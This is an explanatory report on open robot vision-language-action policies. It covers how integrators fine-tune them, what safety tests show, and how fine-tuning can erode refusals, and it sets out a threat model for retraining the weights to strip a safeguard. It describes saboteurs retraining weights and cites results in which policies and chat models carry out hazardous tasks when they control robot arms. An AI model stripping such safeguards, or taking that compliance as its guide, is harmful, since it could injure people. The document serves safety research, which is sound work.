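# Tamper-Resistant Safeguards and the Fine-Tuning of Open Robot Policies

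## Open robot policies and why they are retrained for each robot

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and an instruction into motor commands. Most general-purpose policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers build by taking a model already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further to output motor commands. The term dates from July 2023, when Google announced its RT-2 model. Several developers have since published VLAs with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model and change it.

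A robot policy rarely works well on a robot or in a workplace absent from its training data, so integrators, the companies and laboratories that fit an open policy to their own robots and tasks, nearly always have to train it further first. The freedom to modify an open policy lets them do this, but it also lets anyone else retrain the policy to drop a safeguard or learn a harmful task. For language models, researchers have devised training methods intended to make safeguards survive such retraining. As of December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of these methods on a robot policy, so it is unknown whether they could block harmful use without also blocking integrators.

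### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Engineers traditionally built the software for a robot arm as a chain of separate components for perception, grasping, motion planning and control. *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* (Skrodelis, 2026) explains that a vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces this chain with a single network that learns from human demonstrations. RT-2 is the easiest VLA to follow because its output looked like text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which Google's researchers put a photograph of Taylor Swift on a counter, gave the model a camera image, and asked what action would move a Coke can to her. The model answered with strings of eight whole numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Seven of the numbers set the gripper's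 position in three dimensions, its rotation about three axes, and how far it should open or close. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model produced another string. A task like this could take dozens of rounds.

The robot recordings contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so the model's ability to recognize her came from internet data. It learned arm movements from more than 130,000 demonstrations, which human operators recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. Current VLAs keep that division. The backbone is the pretrained part that handles images and text, and it consists of an image encoder and a language model. The action head, which some developers call the "action expert", outputs motor commands.

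Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write a VLA policy as a conditional probability distribution:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ stands for the camera images up to that moment together with (in most systems) joint positions and similar readings, $l$ is the instruction, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, that is, by imitating a demonstrator. Training lowers the loss

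$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded demonstrations in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $T_i$ is the length of demonstration $i$, and the subscript $i$ marks the actions, observations and instruction that belong to it. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to whatever the human operator did in the same situation. A training step is one update of $\theta$ from one batch of examples. Models with continuous outputs use a different measure of error in place of the log-probability, but they too learn to copy. The formula has no term for the purpose of a task: the dataset alone settles what the robot learns.

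Action heads differ in how they represent and generate actions. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open policy with seven billion parameters, output actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. This makes the actions less precise, because each value is rounded to a bin, and slower to generate, because the tokens are produced one at a time. Newer policies have a separate head that outputs continuous values. In π0 and π0.5, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, this head uses flow matching. It starts from random noise and shifts it in a few steps towards a plausible sequence of movements, guided by what the backbone has computed from the images and the instruction. These heads usually predict a chunk of future actions at once, and the robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the model computes a new one.

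### What a developer releases

Physical Intelligence (2025) released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025, with the stated aim of letting anyone fine-tune it for their own robots and tasks. The repository, *openpi*, also includes a token-based variant, π0-FAST, and, since September 2025, π0.5. It provides base weights trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, versions already fine-tuned for a few common research robots, and scripts for further training.

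In April 2026, NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, a three-billion-parameter policy for humanoid robots (NVIDIA, 2026). Its backbone is the two-billion-parameter model Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and its action head is a 32-layer network that turns noise into motor commands. NVIDIA lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. However, according to CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained*, users need approval on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, to download the backbone.

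Physical Intelligence no longer releases the weights of its newest models. Its announcement *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a hosted service for them: customers upload their demonstrations, the company fine-tunes the model on its own infrastructure, and the customer's robot queries the finished model over the network. Customers of such services have no access to the weights, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains. Someone who has downloaded π0.5, by contrast, can fine-tune it without further contact with the developer. The company cannot see the training data, refuse the training run, or recall the copy.

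### Fitting a policy to a new robot

Embodiment fine-tuning is further training that fits a policy to a new robot's body, sensors, controls and tasks. It begins with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer logs the images, joint positions and commands.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes what this took at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The task was for two robot arms to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package so that the lid would close flat. Operators steered the arms using the tracking of a virtual-reality headset. They recorded around 900 episodes in a mock-up at a Siemens laboratory, and then 2,535 on the factory floor, about ten hours of material. They had to leave out some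 of what a human packer would do, such as shaking the bag to settle its contents. Shaking was hard to demonstrate consistently, and a policy without memory handles repetitive motion poorly. Ten hours is near the middle of the range reported by the developer, Physical Intelligence, which found 1 to 20 hours of data sufficient for a variety of tasks but warned that other users' results might differ.

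The next step is to connect the new robot's joints and cameras to the model's inputs and outputs. For the π0 base models, Physical Intelligence's *Normalization statistics* lists what each output number controls. On a six-joint arm, the first six numbers are joint angles and the seventh is the gripper position. A second arm takes the next seven numbers, and a mobile base takes two more. On a seven-joint arm such as the Franka, the seventh number controls a joint instead, and the eighth controls the gripper. The units can also differ. On the widely used DROID setup, which also uses a Franka arm, the joint numbers are velocities instead of angles.

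The integrator records these assignments in a small configuration file. *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, a guide from the hardware maker Seeed Studio, shows a file that assigns a range of numbers to the arm, the next number to the gripper, and two named camera feeds to the front and side views. If the robot has fewer controls than the model has outputs, the integrator fills the unused outputs with zeros. The recipe in *pi05-piper1h-ea*, a user-published version of π0.5, has an action vector of 32 numbers, 18 of them padding.

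Then comes normalisation. A joint angle in radians and a gripper position between 0 and 1 have different ranges, and training goes better when all of them share one scale. A common method takes the 1st and 99th percentiles of each number in the training data, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$, and rescales every value $x$ to

$$\tilde{x} = 2\,\frac{x - q_{01}}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1$$

which puts nearly all values between −1 and 1. The integrator can compute these percentiles afresh or reuse the ones from pretraining, in which case the new robot's actions look more familiar to the model. Physical Intelligence recommends trying both. A bad choice can ruin the run. If a joint barely moved in the demonstrations, so that $q_{99} - q_{01}$ is 0.002 radians, a reading one tenth of a radian outside that band comes out at about 100 instead of 1. Physical Intelligence lists tiny ranges of this kind as a cause of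 training that diverges.

Some recipes also need a new action head. The π models usually don't, because the padded vector lets the existing head serve robots with different numbers of joints. OpenVLA is the clearest exception. Its original design outputs tokens, but a later recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, adds a head that outputs continuous actions and adapts the rest of the model with LoRA. Orchestra Research's *openvla-oft* documents this recipe. The new head starts untrained and must learn everything from the integrator's data.

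LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the cheaper of the two usual ways to train. The expensive way updates every weight in the model. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in $W$. Training fewer numbers takes less graphics memory. Physical Intelligence says that training all the weights of its open models takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre card, while LoRA takes only 22.5 GB, which fits on a consumer card such as the RTX 4090.

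After training, the integrator runs the policy on the robot and records more demonstrations of the situations in which it fails. Physical Intelligence saw the same loop across very different customers. At Siemens, Zhu and colleagues went through three rounds, each with fewer simplifications than the last, and required at least 70% success before moving to the next. Embodiment fine-tuning is therefore a series of training runs, and the step count of any single run understates the total.

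### How many steps, and which weights

NVIDIA gives two examples of fine-tuning GR00T N1.7. The command in its release post runs for 2,000 steps on one graphics processor, and its tutorial for a humanoid robot, *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)*, runs for 20,000 steps on eight. According to user notes titled *gr00t ffw sg2 finetune*, the software by default freezes the whole backbone and trains only the action head and the projector, a small set of layers that connects the backbone to the action head. The table compares these runs with the ones at Siemens. Its fourth column gives the number of examples the model processes in the whole run, which is steps multiplied by batch size.

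| Run | Weights trained | Steps × batch size | Examples processed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 at Siemens, first two rounds (Zhu and colleagues) | LoRA matrices | 30,000 × 32 | 960,000 | One RTX 5090 |
| π0.5 at Siemens, last round (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights | 60,000 × 128 | 7,680,000 | Company cluster |
| GR00T N1.7, release example (NVIDIA) | Projector and action head, by default | 2,000 × 32 | 64,000 | One GPU |
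| GR00T N1.7, tutorial (NVIDIA) | Image encoder, projector and action head | 20,000 × 96 | 1,920,000 | Eight GPUs |

The 2,000-step figure looks more like a setting for a first trial than a recommended budget, since NVIDIA's own tutorial uses 20,000. Seeed Studio trains for 10,000 steps to have a small arm organise test tubes, and the worked example in Physical Intelligence's repository loads a checkpoint from step 20,000. A serious run takes roughly 10,000 to 60,000 steps. Step counts are a poor way to compare runs, however, because the number of examples per step varies. The longest run in the table has 30 times as many steps as the shortest but processes 120 times as many examples.

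The second column probably matters more for safeguards. Siemens trained all of π0.5's weights, so whatever the backbone had learned from text could change. LoRA leaves the stored backbone weights intact, but its corrections can alter what the backbone computes. Other recipes leave the backbone unchanged. In *Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101 Multi-Task Manipulation* (justinstrong), a user adapts π0.5 to a low-cost arm by freezing the three-billion-parameter backbone and training only the 693 million parameters of the action head on 10,155 episodes from community datasets. NVIDIA's default also freezes the backbone, while its tutorial freezes the language model but trains the image encoder.

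Freezing the backbone would leave any safeguard stored in it unchanged, but the robot might still behave unsafely, because a retrained action head could learn to produce the hazardous motion regardless of the backbone's signal. This is an inference from how the parts connect, and none of these recipes tests it.

There is also some evidence that the head can affect the backbone. Skrodelis reports that attaching a flow-matching head to a pretrained backbone and training both together can weaken the backbone's ability to follow language. To prevent this, Physical Intelligence uses a method it calls knowledge insulation, which blocks the action head's training signal from reaching the backbone and instead trains the backbone on discrete action tokens and language data. The reported damage is to ordinary language following, though, and is not direct evidence about refusals.

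### What happens when the integrator skips it

Skrodelis's master's thesis at the University of Tartu is a useful test of whether this effort is necessary. The robot was a UR5e, a common industrial arm, and the task was to pick up objects on a table and put them in place. π0.5 did not work as downloaded. Skrodelis changed the configuration several times and trained 87 checkpoints, on datasets of up to 50 demonstrations, to get a usable policy. It reached 80% task progress under the conditions of the training data.

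The 80% figure measures progress, which gives credit for part of a task, so it is not a success rate. The thesis abstract says the untrained policy failed but gives no number for it. The fine-tuned policy's skill was also narrow. Skrodelis tested it in 17 conditions, changing one thing at a time (the camera position, the colour of the surface, the objects or the wording). Average progress fell to 40%, and no trial in any condition completed the task.

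Physical Intelligence lists the UR5e among the robots in the pretraining data of π0, on which π0.5 builds. Pretraining on this type of arm evidently did not make up for a different camera arrangement, workspace and control setup. Skrodelis collects other results like this. π0 never managed a grasp on a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed mobile robot, until its users fine-tuned it, after which its success rate reached roughly 60%. OpenVLA scored 0% on an xArm without further training. In an independent test at the University of Pennsylvania, π0-FAST completed only 24% of pick-and-place trials on a Franka arm, even though Physical Intelligence had already fine-tuned the weights on data from that type of arm.

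The thesis used very little data, and a richer dataset might have produced a more reliable policy. But Siemens had 2,535 episodes and a professional team, and the final success rate still fell short of what Zhu and colleagues had expected. In 65% of the failed episodes, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. So the open models need fine-tuning, but it is often not enough.

The best evidence that policies may not need retraining for each robot comes from a newer model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model let a new robot fold laundry although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate for T-shirts on a pair of UR5e arms. It adds that, according to the company, this matches experienced human operators trying the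 task on that robot for the first time. If open policies reached that level, integrators would need to retrain less, and a developer could make the weights harder to change while hindering them less.

I would not lean on this result yet, and neither, it seems, does the company.

The paired UR5e is among the robots in π0's pretraining data, so the test may show that a skill can move between machines the developer already owns, which is easier than working on someone else's robot. The developer also measured the result itself, and π0.7 is not among the three model families that openpi lists. Six months later, the company built its hosted service around customers who fine-tune its latest models on their own data. One of them, the robot maker Almond, spent four days repeatedly training and testing before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

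### The same files, tools and access

Someone who wants a robot to do harm follows the same procedure. They download the same base weights, record demonstrations by remote control, write the same kind of configuration file, and start the same training script. The behaviour-cloning loss is identical, and only the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ differs. With LoRA, the whole job fits on a consumer graphics card, as it does for a small integrator. NVIDIA and Hugging Face have put GR00T 1.7, remote-control software and datasets into LeRobot, a shared open toolkit, which makes the work easier for anyone who does it.

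The existing gates do little to distinguish a saboteur from an integrator. Approval for the GR00T backbone comes before the download, when the user has not yet recorded any demonstrations, and it cannot control what the user does afterwards. A company that hosts the training could inspect the customer's data and decline to train on it. With open weights, no company is in that position, so any technical barrier to harmful retraining would have to be built into the weights themselves. It would have to block a saboteur's training run while allowing an integrator's run of tens of thousands of steps, which might update every weight.

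## What a safeguard in a robot policy is and how ordinary fine-tuning affects it

A safeguard here means a robot policy's trained-in disposition not to carry out harmful instructions or motions. A barrier against tampering built into the policy's weights can only preserve a safeguard that already exists. Chat models usually have an equivalent, because their developers have trained them to decline certain requests, but it is much less clear that open robot policies have one.

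Researchers use the word "safety" for three different properties of a robot policy. The policy may refuse harmful instructions, keep its movements within physical limits whatever the instruction, or lack the skill needed to cause the harm.

### Refusal, physical limits and missing skills

A chat model can refuse in words, but a policy that outputs only motor commands has to refuse through its movements, by holding still or drawing its arm back to a resting position. It also has to refuse before it makes an unsafe movement because, as Li and colleagues point out, a content filter cannot correct the movement afterward.

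For physical limits, the best-known training method comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*. Their policy practises in simulated homes, where it earns a reward for completing its task and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it breaks a safety rule. The rules cover five situations:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but that has left its view
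- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected total cost of breaking rule $i$, and $b_i$ is the budget for that cost. The standard way to solve such a problem turns the constraints into prices:

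$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big[ -J(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \big( J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i \big) \Big]$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the penalty weight for breaking rule $i$. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its budget, so the next updates penalize violations more heavily. It falls once the policy is within budget, so the task reward counts for more.

Zhang and colleagues built SafeVLA from SPOC, a policy trained only in simulation, and compared it with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success and ignores safety. Over three household tasks, SafeVLA's total penalty for safety violations was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and it completed the tasks slightly more often. The difference in penalties was larger on tasks that the robot could not complete. FLaRe's average penalty on these was 71.68, much of it from repeated collisions, compared with 2.20 for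 SafeVLA. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, although Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy on a physical two-armed robot for one pick-up task. A later paper, *ShieldVLA* (2026), reports a penalty 57% lower than SafeVLA's, averaged over five benchmarks.

Rules like these mostly concern collisions and damage, so a policy could hand a knife to a baby and still satisfy nearly all of them, as long as it moved smoothly and touched nothing else.

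A policy can also be harmless in one respect because it lacks a skill, often by accident. The π0.5 that failed on the UR5e arm in Tartu until Skrodelis fine-tuned it would have been just as bad at sabotage. Developers can also try to remove a skill on purpose through unlearning, which is further training meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour and leave the rest intact. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that, after unlearning, several policies no longer completed a prohibited task from the start but did complete it when they took over a robot partway through the task. Those policies evidently still had most of the skill. The paper's own method reduced completion after a takeover to a low rate on simulated tasks.

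### What released policies appear to contain

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety was not yet an explicit part of the design of the most advanced VLAs, including π0. Developers may have added safeguards since then, but later tests of how open policies behave show little sign of them.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the reason someone wants a task done affects what a policy does. They gave each of five simulated kitchen tasks a harmful purpose. In one, the robot had to place cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog ill. The wording implied the harm, stated it as a fact, or announced it outright. Other runs gave a harmless reason of similar length. π0.5 completed 97.1% of the tasks with a harmless reason and between 95.4% and 96.6% of those with a harmful one, and announcing the harm outright made no difference.

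OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 runs when the instruction had no reason attached, but none of the 560 runs that included a reason, whether harmful or harmless. Its developers had fine-tuned it on one fixed instruction per task, and the extra sentence was enough to make it fail. A test using only harmful requests would have counted these failures as refusals, giving the model a perfect refusal rate and making it look much safer than it was.

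The test covered only one kitchen and two policies. Both policies had already been fine-tuned for this set of simulated tasks, so the result does not establish how the base weights of π0.5 would behave.

A backbone that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them when it controls a robot. The best evidence comes from large proprietary models that are not open VLAs. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier chat models on five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and changed only the way the model responded. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the control method. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of trials when they commanded the gripper's position. Three of them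 also commanded the joints directly and refused 41% of those trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

The models often misidentified the object, which explains some of these failures but cannot explain all of them. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues gave the models a list naming the objects. When asked in text for a plan as the robot's controller, the models refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, a toaster or a power bank in water. When given the same list and control of the gripper, they refused none.

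No weights changed between the two conditions. This supports the earlier concern that freezing the backbone during embodiment fine-tuning may preserve a refusal that still has no effect on the arm. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) found something similar inside VLAs that were shown videos of dangerous situations. The backbone responded clearly to the danger, but the action head responded weakly, and in most settings the first movements went towards the hazard.

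### One motion, two contexts

None of these tests fully separates refusal from inability. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to do this with safe/unsafe twins, pairs of tasks that share a scene, starting conditions and type of movement but differ in context, so that one is harmless and the other hazardous. For example, the robot may have to put a power bank on a tray or on a stove, or push an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. If a policy can do the safe task, inability is a poor explanation for its failure on the unsafe one.

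The benchmark has 51 such scenarios in seven categories: electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal, privacy and property hazards. Task completion in simulation is a fragile measure, because an arm can do nearly everything required and then drop the object, so Chen and colleagues record three events in each run. An attempt occurs when the gripper first comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. A commit occurs when the gripper or the object reaches the point just before the harm becomes irreversible, such as the space immediately around the socket. A success occurs when the simulator registers the task as complete, which on an unsafe twin means the harm has happened. An event counts only if the one before it has occurred, so the success rate cannot exceed the commit rate, which cannot exceed the attempt rate.

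These measures help distinguish refusal from failure. A robot that refuses by holding still never reaches an attempt, and one that approaches and then withdraws reaches an attempt but not a commit. A robot that commits and then fails has fumbled the task rather than refused it.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, and none of the training data showed an unsafe instruction or a hazardous outcome. For π0, they updated all the weights for 20,000 steps at a batch size of 32, which is well within the range integrators use. They then tested each policy on the safe tasks and their unsafe twins. The table gives averages over the ten pairs, calculated from the paper's per-task rates.

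| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe commit | Unsafe attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% | 43% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% | 70% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% | 69% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% | 80% |

Policies that were better at safe tasks also completed hazardous ones more often. As each policy trained, its success rates on the paired safe and hazardous tasks rose together. Chen and colleagues call this hazard amplification. An integrator who trains a robot only on harmless work also makes it better at harmful work that needs the same movements.

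π0's unsafe success rate of 33% might suggest that it declined two thirds of the hazardous tasks. The commit rate of 61% rules this out. In nearly half of the runs in which π0 reached the point just before harm, it failed at the last stage. Its commit rate on the safe tasks was 66%, only slightly higher. When the task was to insert something into an outlet, π0 committed a little more often on the unsafe twin (80%) than on the safe one (78%).

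π0 seemed at all cautious on only one task, putting an egg in a microwave. It committed to the action in 35% of the safe runs and 11% of the unsafe ones. But it had never trained on the unsafe version, so an unfamiliar object could explain the drop as well as caution could.

The gap between safe and unsafe task completion was also small on a physical Franka arm. Chen and colleagues ran π0 on five pairs of tasks, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used harmless stand-ins: a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unplugged power strip, and an unlit cigarette. After training on safe demonstrations only, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. It handed the mannequin a safe object in 89% of trials and a hazardous one in 82%.

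This evidence is limited because the four policies were trained to follow instructions, with no examples of declining them. The test therefore measures whether caution arises without being taught, and in these policies it did not.

### Adding refusal, or a judge

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach π0 and VLA-Adapter to refuse. For each hazardous instruction, they used software to generate a demonstration in which the robot starts the task, approaches the work area and returns to its resting position without reaching the commit point. They mixed these refusals with the safe demonstrations in equal numbers and trained as before.

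In simulation, π0's unsafe success rate fell from 33% to 4% and its unsafe commit rate from 61% to 6%, while its safe success rate stayed at 36%. The fall in commits shows that the robot was now stopping early rather than failing at the end. On the Franka arm, unsafe success fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. Safe success was stable on average, at 47.4%, but changed on individual tasks. It rose from 37% to 55% for discarding a cigarette safely and fell from 42% to 35% for the safe twin of throwing away valuables.

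A VLA can therefore learn to refuse through the same behaviour cloning that teaches its other skills, with little loss of those skills. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly on twins that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Failures on obvious hazards, such as inserting something into an outlet, had largely disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had partly learned to react to surface cues. The refusal demonstrations also came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the low failure rates are little evidence of how the policy would handle hazards it had never practised refusing.

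The other remedy added a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and left π0's weights unchanged. Qwen3-VL-32B received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the intended action, and judged whether the robot should proceed. It did this at the start of the task and again roughly every 20 control steps. If it judged the action unsafe, the robot held still.

The judge's average recall, the share of unsafe tasks it flagged, was 0.77. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but only about three quarters of the chemical and food hazards and none of the property hazards. It gave throwing valuables in the bin a risk score of 0.10 out of 1 and allowed it. π0 had done this in 41% of trials on the physical arm. The judge also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category and 22% of those in the personal category.

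Such a judge is one of several checks that operate outside the policy, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run the policy without it. Refusal training does put a safeguard in the weights. However, Chen and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the refusing policy again for new work, so their results don't show whether the safeguard would last through an integrator's next training run.

### Losing a safeguard by accident

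Accidental loss happens when fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose weakens a safeguard. The concern comes from research on language models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that chat models became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. The effect was weaker than with harmful data, but it meant that a customer could damage a safeguard unintentionally. Those models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and both the safeguard and the new training data were text.

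A more recent study used a type of model closer to robotics but a type of data further from it. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open vision-language model, on about 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions about ordinary images, and another model scored how harmful its answers were, from 0 to 100. The score rose from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 70.71 after. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, the score was 39.12.

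That last figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment that used a smaller LoRA correction and entirely harmful data. One of the two may be a copying error. Both results also concern harmful or contaminated data, and an integrator's recordings of a robot packing boxes are neither. A more useful result for robotics is that, with the smallest LoRA correction, questions in text alone produced a score of only 1.19, while questions with images produced 39.12. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only in text would have missed nearly all of the damage.

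Direct evidence on robot training concerns knowledge rather than refusal, but the two are connected: a robot cannot refuse to put a power bank on a stove unless it can recognise both. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act2Answer, a test in which a robot answers questions with its arm. Two pictures lie on a simulated table, the instruction describes one, and the robot has to place a cube on it. The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories. The robot faces each question twice, with the pictures swapped, so that always choosing the left side earns no credit. Kachaev and colleagues tested seven VLAs this way and gave nine vision-language models corresponding questions in text.

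In most categories, the original vision-language models scored roughly 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the VLAs built from them. The comparison is clearest for OpenVLA, because the study also tested its backbone, Prismatic, and a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned further on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations.

| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA (arm) | OpenVLA after further imitation training (arm) |
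|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% | 45% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 42% |
| Telling the time | 96% | 49% | 37% |
| Traffic signs and rules | 76% | 46% | 46% |

A robot that chose a picture at random would score 50%. OpenVLA could still identify colours, but it scored about the same as chance on the other four subjects. The further fine-tuning lowered most scores again, although scores below 50% are partly due to cubes that landed on neither picture or instructions that the robot misinterpreted. A version that Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned on the same type of task with reinforcement learning lost very little.

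The first two columns come from different tests, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of answering with a robot arm. π0's backbone, PaliGemma, scored close to 50% in every category of the text test, including colour, so the comparison gives no evidence that π0 lost anything. The models may also retain some knowledge that doesn't reach their actions. When Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the models' internal activations, the best one reached about 65% accuracy in π0's backbone but only 55% in its action head. Magma, which trained on image-and-text data alongside robot data, scored far above the other VLAs in most categories.

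Karne and Balaji used a similar method to look for signs of harm itself in a model's activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations to separate harmful from harmless instructions, then measured how often a harmful instruction ranked above a harmless one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The backbones of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored close to 1 before robot training. Afterwards, the score for instructions that only implied the harm fell by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in π0.5. For instructions that stated it openly, the score fell by 0.14 and 0.03, respectively.

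A signal that a simple classifier can no longer detect may still be present in another form. A classifier that only counted words also scored between 0.97 and 1, so the original signal may have partly reflected vocabulary. Both policies had already been fine-tuned for the test tasks, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from general robot training and how much from the kind of fine-tuning an integrator does.

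Robotics researchers broadly agree that a vision-language model loses some of its original abilities when it is turned into a VLA. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute this to the mismatch between internet data and robot data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that the original abilities are largely lost, and *ChatVLA-2* (2025), whose method aims to keep them, reports that many disappear anyway. However, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that a finished VLA forgets little as it learns new tasks one after another.

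These claims are compatible, because the first round of robot training could erase much of what a backbone learned from text and images, while later rounds disturb the robot's own skills much less. If so, a refusal that a policy learned as a movement from demonstrations might outlast one it inherited from text. This is a guess, since none of this work measured refusals before and after an integrator's fine-tuning.

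### What there is to protect

Accidental loss of refusal is mostly a hypothetical problem for the open policies that researchers have tested. π0.5 followed instructions regardless of the reason for them, and π0 treated hazardous tasks almost the same as their harmless counterparts. If a policy never learned to refuse, there is no refusal for a saboteur to remove or for tamper resistance to preserve. A developer would have to add a safeguard first, and the choice of safeguard affects what tamper resistance would have to do.

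Training on refusal demonstrations is the most direct way to add a safeguard. It worked well on the Franka arm, but an integrator's dataset would normally contain no refusals, so nothing in the behaviour-cloning loss would preserve the learned refusals over tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A protected policy would have to keep its refusals after this ordinary fine-tuning as well as after a deliberate attack.

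Learned physical limits raise a different problem, because a safe speed or reach depends on the robot's body. An integrator may therefore need to change the behaviour that the developer wants to lock.

Removing a skill would protect against people who can't or won't teach it to the policy again. But when a hazardous task and a harmless one need the same movement, as the twins do, the developer can't remove it for one without removing it for both.

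## The conditions a tamper-resistant robot policy would have to meet

Suppose a developer has taught a robot policy to refuse, as Chen and colleagues did with π0, and now wants to publish the weights. Tamper resistance is the degree to which that refusal survives deliberate changes to the weights. Measuring it requires specifying what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as a successful attack. Researchers have defined both for language models, and most of their definitions apply to robots with some changes.

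### The developer moves once

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a defence as a one-time change that the developer makes to the weights before the attacker starts training. The attacker then has full control. They choose the data, the training objective, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of steps, and they can start over from the released copy. They may also change the model's architecture, which in a robot policy includes replacing the action head. Integrators who follow the OpenVLA-OFT recipe also replace the action head, so a new head does not indicate an attack.

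*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) makes the usual assumption that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because at that point they could train their own model without safeguards. This assumption is also fair for robots, since few saboteurs could collect the 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0. However, a saboteur could download an older, unprotected policy such as π0.5 instead. Nothing in the new weights can prevent this, so tamper resistance matters only to the extent that the new policy can do things the old ones can't.

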